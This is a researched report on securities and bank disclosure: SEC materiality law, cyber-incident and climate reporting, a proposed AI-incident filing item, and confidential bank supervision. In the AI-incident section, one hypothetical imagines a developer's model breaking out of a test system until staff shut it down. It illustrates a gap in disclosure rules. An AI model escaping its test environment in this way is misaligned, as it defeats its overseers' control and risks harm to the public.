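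Most corporate fraud probably never comes to light. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much goes undetected by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which collapsed in 2002. These companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely, as did regulators and the press. Frauds came to light about three times as often at these companies as at others. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, ordinary scrutiny catches about one fraud in three. The extra scrutiny surely missed some, so the true share could be lower. Using the one-in-three figure, the paper estimates that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a range of 7% to 14%.

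Disclosure may still have deterred fraud, since nobody knows how much there would be without it. Greenstone and colleagues cite the legal historian Joel Seligman's view that before 1964 most securities fraud occurred at companies that did not have to report regularly to the SEC. That is consistent with deterrence, but dishonest managers may instead have preferred the market with fewer rules.

Regular reporting can encourage milder bad behaviour. In a survey of about 400 executives that John Graham and colleagues published in 2005, 78% said they would give up at least a little long-term value to make earnings look smoother. But the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Benedikt Downar and colleagues whose results suggest that more frequent reports help shareholders stop managers misusing a company's resources.

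### Companies outside the system

A company can avoid regular reporting by staying private. It must report if it lists its shares on an exchange, sells securities in a registered public offering, or has enough assets and shareholders. A private company can still raise very large sums by selling shares only to investment funds and to people whom the law treats as rich or experienced enough to look after themselves. Those investors can demand information as a condition of investing, but nobody has to publish it.

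The JOBS Act of 2012 made it easier for companies to stay private. Until then, a company with more than $10 million in assets had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders, which helped push Google and Facebook into the public markets. The Act raised the limit to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who do not meet a wealth or experience test, and stopped counting employees who received shares as pay. The law counts holders "of record", so a fund with thousands of investors may count as one. A company can therefore grow very large before it has to publish accounts, as Anthropic did before it filed to go public in October 2026.

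Private companies still face the general ban on securities fraud. Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million from private investors while exaggerating what its machines could do. The SEC charged it with fraud in 2018, but only after employees spoke to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. Theranos never had to file public accounts, so outsiders had much less information to check its claims against.

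The JOBS Act was also meant to encourage companies to go public by loosening the initial requirements. An "emerging growth company", now defined as one with annual revenue below $1.235 billion, can go public with fewer years of audited accounts and skip an outside audit of its financial controls. It can keep this status for about five years.

Whether disclosure costs keep companies private is politically disputed. Thomson Reuters' *Chair Atkins* quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, who blames heavy rules for the number of listed companies falling roughly 40% from more than 7,800 in 1994. A study the SEC cites, by Michael Dambra and colleagues, gives him some support, finding that more companies went public after the JOBS Act. But Michael Ewens and colleagues estimated in 2024 that regulatory costs explain only about 7% of the decline in the likelihood of going public after 2000, and abundant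 private money seems to have mattered more.

### The plan for half-yearly reports

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies choose each year whether to replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. They would still have to file annual reports and report specific events. American companies reported half-yearly from 1955 until the SEC switched to quarterly reports in 1970. The European Union and Britain dropped compulsory quarterly reporting in the 2010s, and Japan did so in 2024.

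Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a law firm's summary of the public response, gives the SEC's cost estimates. Three quarterly reports cost a company about $330,000 a year, and one half-yearly report would cost about $132,000. The $198,000 saved each year would equal 2.2% of the value of a $9 million company, but only 0.002% of a $10 billion one. The case for an exemption from quarterly reporting is therefore fairly good for the smallest companies but poor for the largest.

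The real saving may also be smaller than the estimate. Many companies have to give their lenders quarterly figures anyway, so they would still prepare the figures and only stop publishing them. Lenders would then know more than shareholders. The SEC cites a 2023 study by Robert Stoumbos, who found that the information gap between better- and worse-informed investors widens steadily until the next earnings announcement.

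Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026) reports Atkins's view that critics have misunderstood a proposal that lets companies choose how often to report. Companies whose investors want quarterly figures could keep publishing them. The weakness in this argument, which the SEC itself describes, is that investors also use one company's results to judge its competitors and suppliers, and a company deciding how often to report has little reason to consider that use. Managers with bad news may also welcome a longer wait before reporting it.

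There is less evidence on how often companies should report than either side suggests. The best study of mandated disclosure looked at companies that joined the system in 1964, which had to file only half-yearly interim reports, so it does not support requiring quarterly ones. Evidence from Britain and Singapore suggests that reporting less often has little effect on how much companies invest, although Goodwin notes that many opponents of less frequent reporting point to lower trading volumes there.

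More than 63,000 people and organizations had sent the SEC individual letters by the July deadline, and about 99% of the letters opposed the plan. But people who write letters are rarely typical, and in a January 2026 survey of investors described by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, only 62% opposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones.

The SEC has also proposed cutting other disclosures, including details of executive pay, as Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reported in November. It has few commissioners to debate these cuts. Congress designed it to have five, but it has had two since October, neither of them a Democrat. Behar (2026), in *A one-person quorum*, a hostile opinion article, explains that under a rule change in September one commissioner can act alone if the other is disqualified from a matter. As of 24 November,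 half-yearly reporting was still only a proposal, and companies still had to file every quarter. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), published that day, set out four professors' objections to the change.

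## How do companies decide which uncertain risks to disclose?

American companies must disclose some facts however unimportant they seem, such as top executives' pay. For most risks, though, a company must judge whether the risk is important enough to report, often long before anyone knows whether the harm will happen. The legal test is materiality, which depends on what the company's investors would care about. Large risks to shareholders usually count, but a much larger risk to everyone else may not.

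### What counts as material

The materiality test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries, which already owned 34% of TSC, had arranged to buy all of TSC's assets, and the two companies sent shareholders a statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about National's influence over TSC. An appeals court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It ruled that an omitted fact is material only if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important" when voting.

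Shareholders must show that the omitted fact would probably have made a significant difference to the "total mix" of information available, but not that it would have changed anyone's vote. Whether a fact is material therefore depends partly on what the company has already published. National and TSC had told shareholders that National's president sat on TSC's board, but not that he chaired it. Shareholders already had that information about his roles, so the Court refused to declare the missing detail material without a trial.

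The importance of an event is harder to judge when it may never happen. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a company that publicly and falsely denied three times that it was discussing a merger. Shareholders who had sold before the deal complained that they had missed the higher price. The company argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on a price and structure. The Court rejected this argument and extended the 1976 test to securities fraud in general. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its expected magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". A small company's talks about selling itself can therefore be material at an early stage, even though most early talks fail.

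A company worth $50 billion might face two risks. The first is a 2% chance that a faulty product will cost it $20 billion in recalls and lost sales. The second is a 2% chance that another product will do $500 billion of damage to people who have never dealt with the company. Most of them could not prove who had harmed them, so the company would expect to pay only $1 billion.

The company's expected loss, which is probability times size, is $400 million from the first risk and $20 million from the second. The expected harm to everyone is $400 million from the first and $10 billion from the second. Courts don't simply multiply probability by magnitude, but in *Basic* the Supreme Court measured magnitude by an event's significance to the company that issued the shares. So only the first risk clearly counts under the test, although the second carries 25 times as much expected harm.

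The second risk could still become material if the company expected a ban, a boycott or a ruinous lawsuit. Even then, shareholders can lose only the $50 billion their shares are worth, so they have no financial reason to distinguish a $50 billion disaster from a $500 billion one.

### Weak evidence and silence

The first evidence of a danger is often a few complaints. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued a drug company that had received reports of people losing their sense of smell after using its cold remedy, Zicam. Zicam products brought in about 70% of the company's revenue, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance Requirement in 10b-5 Action*. Losing those sales would clearly have been serious, so the argument was about how likely that was.

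Matrixx argued that such reports were material only if they were statistically significant, meaning too numerous for chance to be a likely explanation. Otherwise, it said, companies would flood the market with unreliable information. The justices unanimously disagreed. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* explains that a few reports alone are still not enough. A court also considers their source, content and context, so a specialist's account of several patients with the same rare injury may count for more than many vague complaints.

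Investors evidently react to evidence short of scientific proof. Matrixx's share price fell 24%, from $13.05 on 5 February 2004 to $9.94 the next day, according to the National Law Review.

However, a company does not always have to disclose a material fact. Matrixx was vulnerable to the investors' lawsuit partly because it had called any link between Zicam and loss of smell "completely unfounded and misleading". If it had said nothing about the link, the investors would have had a much weaker case.

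The Court made this clearer in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to apply from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%.

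SEC rules require companies to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their results. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken this duty and therefore committed fraud. The Court held that investors cannot sue for a "pure omission" under the main anti-fraud rule. They can sue over a half-truth, such as praising demand for storage without mentioning the coming limit, but they must identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

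Companies therefore have a reason to say as little as possible about a risk. But people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the registration statement omits a required material fact, and the SEC can enforce its own rules if it notices that something is missing.

### Cyberattacks and the four-day deadline

Listed companies have had specific duties to report cyberattacks since December 2023. Before that, SEC staff issued guidance in 2011 and the Commission issued its own in 2018. Erik Gerding, who was then running the SEC division that reviews company filings, wrote in *Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2023) that reporting had improved but remained inconsistent.

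Under the new Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company must describe a material cyber incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. It may leave out technical details that would hinder its response. It must also describe in each annual report how it manages cyber risk and who oversees the work.

The company has four business days to report an incident after deciding that it is material. If it discovers a break-in on Monday 2 March and concludes on Monday 16 March that the break-in is material, its report is due on Friday 20 March, 18 days after the discovery.

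Gerding explains that companies often cannot tell how serious an attack is on the day they discover it, and that some face attacks every day. If the deadline ran from discovery, they would have to report attacks they did not yet understand. Nuclear operators do have deadlines that run from an event or its discovery, but their rules list the kinds of event they must report.

The drawback is that the company controls when the filing period starts. The SEC requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" but sets no fixed time limit. The company may file an incomplete report and add to it later, so missing details do not excuse lateness. The Attorney General can authorize a delay where disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

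Companies did not seem to exploit this freedom at first. The first 11 to report filed an average of 5.45 business days after detecting the attack, and eight of them filed within four business days (Morrison, 2024, *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends*). But Morrison's count ended in late March 2024, so it would have missed a company that spent four months deciding.

Nine of the 11 did not identify any material impact, even though Item 1.05 is for material incidents, so they were probably filing to be safe. In May 2024 Gerding asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material, and to report others under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for any news a company thinks important. According to Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions*, his reason was that mixing the two would confuse investors.

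Companies quickly shifted toward the voluntary item. Of 41 that reported incidents between April 2024 and February 2025, 26 used it and 15 used the mandatory one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025).

The gap has since widened. By 21 May 2026, 29 companies had filed under the mandatory item and 50 under the voluntary one, including five that had used both, according to Debevoise, a law firm whose figures are reported by ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Debevoise had already counted 26 mandatory filers in February 2025, according to *Cyber Disclosure* (2025). If the firm counted the same way both times, only three more companies reported a material incident in the next 15 months.

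That is a very small number for a market of several thousand companies. Serious attacks on listed companies may be rare, or companies may be reluctant to call an attack material; the counts do not distinguish between these explanations. The voluntary reports give investors information that the rule does not require. They also let a company look open without admitting that an attack was serious. At most five of the 50 companies later reported the same incident as material.

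The reports have improved somewhat. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes letters in which SEC staff pressed companies for more detail on the impact of attacks, and Greenberg Traurig found that recent reports were more detailed. But first reports are often incomplete. Morrison's *Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (2025) summarizes an analysis of 54 companies, about a third of which filed more than once on the same incident.

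Share prices suggest that companies used to withhold news of the worst cyberattacks. In a 2018 study, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that companies disclosed with those that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% for withheld ones. Part of this difference may be because outsiders are more likely to discover severe attacks, and investors may also have been punishing the concealment. The study shows why the SEC wanted a disclosure rule, but it predates the 2023 rule and so can't show whether that rule worked.

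The SEC's best-known cybersecurity case mostly failed. Hackers had planted malicious code in SolarWinds software that many government agencies used, and the company disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's defences. A federal judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, including those about how the company first reported the attack. He allowed a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website to continue, but the SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025.

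ComplianceHub.Wiki treats the lawsuit as a precedent and predicts that the SEC will enforce the 2023 rule in 2026 or 2027. The lawsuit's outcome makes that prediction doubtful. As of May 2026, the SEC had not brought a formal case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 report.

### Climate and the argument over lists

The SEC also moved from guidance to a specific rule on climate change, but later abandoned the rule. In its 2010 guidance, it explained that existing duties might require a company to discuss a new emissions law, falling demand for a polluting product or storm damage to its factories, if the effect was material.

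In March 2024 the SEC commissioners voted 3–2 for a much more detailed rule covering greenhouse gas emissions, the management of climate risks, and the effects of severe weather on a company's accounts. Larger companies would have had to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they bought, but only if these were material. The rule set a numerical threshold for severe weather costs instead. A company with a pre-tax profit of $1 billion would have had to itemize them once they reached 1% of that profit, or $10 million.

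No company has had to comply with the SEC's climate disclosure rule. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 while the courts considered it. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule, and in September a federal appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence. On 29 May 2026, the SEC proposed repealing the rule completely (*Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). The public had 60 days from official publication to comment, and the suspended rule formally remained in place in the meantime.

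The two sides disagree about how much power Congress gave the SEC. The SEC now argues that the climate rule dramatically exceeded its authority and went well beyond the concerns of securities law. Supporters point out that securities laws let the agency make rules in the public interest or for the protection of investors. In a footnote to its 1976 decision, the Supreme Court called this a "broad statutory authority". But the Court was discussing rules on shareholder votes, so the phrase only modestly supports the case for a rule on emissions.

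The SEC also argues that the information would not benefit investors enough to justify its substantial cost, and that the burden would discourage companies from going public. Supporters reply that many investors already spend money collecting and estimating this information, so standard figures would save them effort. Neither side can point to results, because the rule never took effect.

A broader disagreement is over whether the SEC should list what companies must report or let them apply a general test. Climate matters far more to a chain of beach hotels than to a software company, so a list that suits one will waste the other's time. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has ordered a review of Regulation S-K, its main list of non-financial disclosures. According to Debevoise (2026), he complains that the list has grown dramatically since 1982 and now requires companies to report "undisputably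 immaterial" information. Like the Court in 1976, he warns of an avalanche of unimportant information.

One argument for a list is that companies report different things in different ways under a general test, which was the SEC's reason for the cybersecurity rule. A list also stops managers from persuading themselves that an embarrassing fact is unimportant. This is probably why it makes sense to list executive pay, which managers would often rather not discuss and shareholders want to compare between companies. Emissions share some of these features, but their link to profits is much weaker for most businesses.

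### Counting harm to other people

Supporters and opponents of the American climate rule mostly argued about what investors need. Europe's sustainability reporting rules, adopted in 2022, go further. Under their principle of "double materiality", a company must report a matter that could affect its finances, which is close to the American test. It must also report a matter if the company could significantly affect people or the environment, even if this would cost it nothing. For harm that may never happen, the company weighs how likely it is against how grave, widespread and hard to repair it would be.

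The 2% chance of $500 billion in damage to outsiders would very probably pass the second test. But shareholders have little reason to punish a company for omitting such a risk, so the law depends on auditors, regulators and campaigners to notice the omission.

The European Union has since excluded most of the companies that the law would have covered. Under changes agreed in December 2025, the law applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. These companies must still apply both tests.

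### A proposal for AI incidents

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the SEC's approach to cybersecurity disclosure to AI, with a new Form 8-K item for material AI incidents, a standing section on AI in the annual report, and SEC guidance on what counts as material. Under the new item, a company would have to report when an AI failure or change had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. The paper's examples are a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on.

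A study of AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 found 7,856 filings from 1,741 companies. Most announced commercial news such as partnerships and licensing deals, and few mentioned safety. Among the filings with enough extractable text, a small language model classified the tone of 4,952 (two-thirds) as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral.

These figures show that companies use the form mainly to advertise their AI business. Nobody has a full list of incidents, so we can't tell how many the companies left out. Annual reports offer better evidence of a gap in disclosure. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis in which 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 reports. They also cite academic research that found much of the wording superficial.

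They also say that the cybersecurity rule "seems to have worked", with faster and more comparable reports. The early filings partly support this, but the later counts are less encouraging. If companies treated AI incidents as they have treated cyberattacks, a new disclosure item might produce a few mandatory reports a year and a larger number of voluntary ones.

Materiality also depends on a company's size. A $500 million loss from an AI failure would be 10% of the value of a $5 billion company, which would almost certainly have to report it. The same loss would be 0.025% of the value of a $2 trillion company, which might not have to. The largest technology companies could therefore have a greater number of harmful incidents than a small firm but report fewer.

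The new item would not cover private companies. Strauss and colleagues would require companies to start public reporting once they had raised a set amount privately, perhaps $1 billion, or had 250 shareholders. They would also count each investor behind a fund as a shareholder, instead of counting the fund as one. Even without these changes, the new item would cover Anthropic once it goes public, as it plans to.

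A bigger objection is that a test based on investors' interests can miss harm to the public. Suppose an AI developer's model breaks out of a test system, and staff shut it down before it does any damage. Customers notice nothing and earnings do not change, so the company would probably not have to report the incident under the proposed item. A safety regulator would still want to know about it, because the next model might do damage.

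Strauss and colleagues prefer a materiality standard to rules based on a model's abilities because investors, courts and company boards already understand materiality. They accept that no disclosure system will deal with every AI risk. Their proposed guidance would also tell companies to watch for changes in safety guardrails and in how often models produce harmful output, but such changes would only prompt a company to consider whether investors needed to know.

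Some investors have reason to care about harm to others. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money if one developer's accident damaged the rest of the economy, so it might want to know about a near miss that did not affect the developer's own profits. That is a good argument for counting wider harm, but it fits badly with *Basic*, which focuses on the company that issued the shares. The argument also leaves out injuries that barely affect the value of any company.

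## What does confidential bank supervision achieve, and what does it hide?

Bank examiners see far more of a bank than its shareholders do, and they can order it to change. The best studies suggest that banks under closer supervision take fewer risks without earning less. But almost everything examiners learn stays secret, so outsiders usually can't judge how well the examiners did their job until a bank has failed.

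### What examiners see and what they can order

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with national charters. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervise state-chartered banks jointly with state regulators. The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks.

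Examiners can demand nearly any record a bank keeps. They read loan files, test the bank's models and question its managers. Most banks get a full examination every 12 or 18 months. The agencies assign full-time teams to the largest banks, and some of these examiners have desks inside the bank. Nuclear regulators also station inspectors on site, and some AI companies have recently tried a similar arrangement with outside assessors.

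Each examination ends with a report and a rating known as CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors do, and liquidity is the bank's ability to pay out cash on demand. Examiners score each component from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically weak), then give the bank an overall score, which need not be the average. In the speech *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, explains that a rating can affect a bank's deposit insurance premiums, its borrowing costs and how regulators treat its applications.

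The report also lists problems the bank has to fix, which the Fed calls "matters requiring attention" or, if urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". If the bank is slow, the agency can negotiate a private agreement called a memorandum of understanding, and then issue a formal order backed by fines. Formal orders are generally public, unlike the earlier steps.

Ratings, examination reports and the letters about them are confidential supervisory information. A bank may not advertise even a good rating, and Bowman notes that employees who disclose such information without approval risk criminal penalties. A listed bank therefore has to tell investors about a material weakness without revealing that examiners found it. The public can read every bank's quarterly accounts, and the FDIC publishes the number of "problem banks" but not their names.

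### The argument over secrecy

The usual argument for secrecy is that publishing a bad rating could cause a run. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits and $2 billion in cash. Examiners lower its rating to 4 and publish it, and a quarter of the deposits are withdrawn. The bank has to raise another $500 million by selling loans quickly, probably at a loss, which frightens the remaining depositors. It may fail within a week, even if it could have fixed its problems in a year.

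Some evidence for this comes from 1932, when newspapers printed lists of banks that had secretly borrowed from a government rescue agency. The economist Sriya Anbil found in 2018 that the named banks lost 5 to 9% of their deposits relative to banks that had borrowed without being named. That was during the Depression, before federal deposit insurance, and an emergency loan is more alarming than a mediocre rating. Regular publication of ratings might also cause less panic than a sudden leak. Still, the danger is real for a bank with many deposits above today's insurance limit of $250,000.

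Supporters also argue that bankers are more candid when competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can't read what they say. This is plausible but hard to test. Examiners can demand documents even from an unwilling bank, so candour matters mostly for things nobody has written down, such as a manager's doubts about a large borrower.

Because supervision is confidential, outsiders cannot check either the bank or the examiner. Bowman complains that secrecy can shield abusive examiners and that it discourages banks from sharing what they know about fraud and cyberattacks. Other critics think examiners are too gentle. Both criticisms of examiners could be right about different banks, but the confidentiality rules make it very difficult for outsiders to tell which problem is more common.

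### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

Examiners spend more time on troubled banks, so simply comparing banks that get more and less attention would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using differences between the Fed's 12 districts. Each district's staff concentrate on its largest banks, so a bank that ranks fourth in a district with few big banks may get more attention than a bank of the same size in New York.

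Records of how supervisors spent their time confirm that they spent more hours on a bank if it was among the top five in its district. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, summarized an early version of the work, which put the difference at 15 to 50%. If supervisors spent 1,000 hours on a bank outside the top five, they would spend between 1,150 and 1,500 on a similar bank in the top five.

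The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This is good evidence that more of examiners' time makes banks safer, although a bank that dominates its region may be steadier for other reasons. The three economists worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in the answer. All the supervision they compared was confidential, so the study cannot show whether secrecy helped.

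It matters who does the examining, too. State-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a legally fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this as a natural experiment, since the calendar decided who came next and the bank's condition did not. Their sample covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

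According to the published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators*, federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did at the same banks, and state examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse asset quality under federal examiners. The quality of their loans presumably did not change whenever the examiners did, so what banks reported must have depended partly on who was examining them.

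Agarwal and colleagues found that the banks whose state examiners were most lenient, relative to federal ones, were more likely to get into severe trouble later. This suggests that the federal examiners' tougher ratings reflected real problems. The researchers traced the gap between state and federal ratings to state regulators' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by the banks.

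### Jobs, deference and capture

Capture occurs when a regulator gradually comes to serve or defer to the firms it oversees. One possible cause is career incentives, as when an examiner overlooks a problem because she wants a job at the bank. Another is a shared outlook. An examiner who spends years with the same bankers may come to trust their judgement over her own, even if she has no wish to work for them. Making examiners wait before they can join a bank would address the first cause but not the second.

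Bank regulators often change jobs. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) draws on the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former regulators. Cochrane (2014), an economist, noted on his blog that about 10% of the people in the sample moved between regulation and industry each year.

Lucca and colleagues found that people moved between regulators and industry, in both directions, more often when enforcement was intense. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should have left for industry when enforcement was light. They think the pattern fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which banks hire examiners for their knowledge of the rules. That knowledge is worth more when the rules are strict or complicated, so an ambitious examiner has a reason to be demanding, and perhaps to favour needless complexity.

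The study weakens the popular account of the revolving door but does not refute it. CVs don't show what regulators ignored before they changed jobs, and a few senior officials could do a lot of damage without changing the averages. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated. A ban would have a drawback, because regulators already struggle to keep staff. Three years after starting, 88% of those who joined in 1988 were still in regulation, compared with 64% of those who joined in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*.

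The evidence that examiners defer to banks is less systematic. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed's president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to investigate why its examiners had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report, based on interviews with staff, described excessive deference to banks, a habit of seeking consensus and a fear of speaking up. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. The report was confidential until the commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011.

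Beim recommended hiring outspoken people even if they proved disruptive. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to soften this finding and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014.

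In one recording, a senior Fed official called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The examiners raised it cautiously with Goldman, and the deal stood. The New York Fed rejected Segarra's account and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy. The recordings are strong evidence of timidity in the meetings they cover and fit what Beim had heard two years earlier, but they cannot show how typical those meetings were.

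Examiners also have a practical reason to be timid. They depend on a bank's staff to explain what they are looking at, so they want to keep the relationship friendly. The candour that secrecy is meant to encourage can therefore make it harder for them to confront the bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology start-ups and held their cash. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and had asked for another $100 billion by the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

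Examiners had known for some time that Silicon Valley Bank was badly run. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that, according to the Federal Reserve, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the end of 2022, about three times as many as its peers. In November 2021 the Fed had issued six findings on how the bank managed liquidity, including weaknesses in its plans for a sudden loss of deposits. In the summer of 2022 examiners lowered its management rating and began preparing a memorandum of understanding, which they still had not delivered when the bank failed more than seven months later.

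Examiners were slower to act on interest-rate risk. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 they noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed this risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they did.

The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its April review that supervisors did not fully appreciate SVB's weaknesses as it grew, and were too slow to make it fix the ones they found. It also blamed SVB's managers, looser rules after a 2018 law, and a shift towards less assertive supervision. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticizing them. This looks more like deference caused by policy than by examiners seeking jobs at banks. SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, whose staff examined the bank, but such directors have no part in supervision,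 so his seat is weak evidence of capture.

Michael Barr, who led the review, was then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, and the review put some of the blame on policies that predated him. Bowman, who now holds the post, argues instead that examiners covered too many subjects and so played down the two risks that destroyed the bank. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) similarly complained that bank examination had come to resemble management consulting.

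These explanations are compatible. The list of thirty-one findings was long, and mixing paperwork problems with threats to the bank's survival made the threats easier to put off. Either way, examiners had enough information to act much earlier than they did. A deadline for escalating unfixed problems might have saved the bank, but more disclosure to the Fed probably would not have.

Because the Fed's findings were confidential, nobody outside could press it to act faster. Publishing them might have started the run sooner, though perhaps while the bank was smaller or its losses were lower. But the public also had a serious warning in SVB's accounts, which showed that at the end of 2022 the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, almost as much as its shareholders' equity. Most depositors did not react until March 2023.

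### Ways to keep examiners independent

Regulators have tried several remedies for capture, but there is little direct evidence that most of them work. Since 2004, federal law has made senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they recently oversaw. This rule addresses career incentives, which the studies suggest are the smaller problem.

The agencies also rotate the people who lead teams at large banks, typically after about five years. A newcomer has fewer friendships to protect but needs time to understand a complicated bank. The closest thing to a test is the study of state and federal examiners. Every other rotation brought in tougher examiners, but the more lenient agency then partly undid their work. The study covers rotation between agencies, so it offers little evidence about replacing one Fed examiner with another.

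A second team can compare banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Fed moved much of the authority over the largest banks from New York to a national committee and made more use of examinations that cover one subject at several banks at once. A team that has read five banks' plans for a cash shortage can recognize a weak one, and it has no long relationship with any of the banks. These are good reasons to expect second teams to reduce deference, but there is no study of them comparable to the one on supervisory hours.

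Inspectors general investigate the regulators. The Fed's inspector general found in 2014 that the New York Fed had identified risks in a JPMorgan Chase trading unit and planned to examine it, but had not done so when the unit lost more than $6 billion in 2012. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) called for guidance requiring examiners to assess relevant financial indicators as well as forward-looking risks. Such reviews are public and often blunt. The law requires a material loss review when a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum, which is too late to help that bank.

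### Stress tests and the danger of teaching the test

Stress tests are the main exception to secrecy. The Fed estimates how much capital each large bank would have left after a hypothetical severe recession and publishes each bank's result by name.

The first American stress test came in 2009, when investors did not believe what banks said about their mortgage losses. Supervisors tested 19 institutions and told 10 to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine of the 10 found private money within six months (Barr 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). Bank shares recovered after the results came out, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis.

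Publication helped, but how much is unclear, because the government had also promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it. Barr, who was at the Treasury at the time, accepts that this promise played a big role. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino found in a 2014 study that investors had largely guessed which banks would fall short, but learned something from the size of the shortfalls. So the test gave investors new information even about some of the most closely watched companies in the world. It also gives some reason to doubt that publishing bad news about banks always causes panic, at least when the government is ready to help.

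Since 2020 each bank's stress-test result has helped set its capital requirement. If a bank's ratio of capital to risk-adjusted assets falls by 3 percentage points in the test and its planned dividends equal another 0.5% of those assets, it must hold extra capital equal to 3.5% of them. The minimum extra is 2.5%. Banks therefore gain a lot from doing well on the test, whether or not they are safer.

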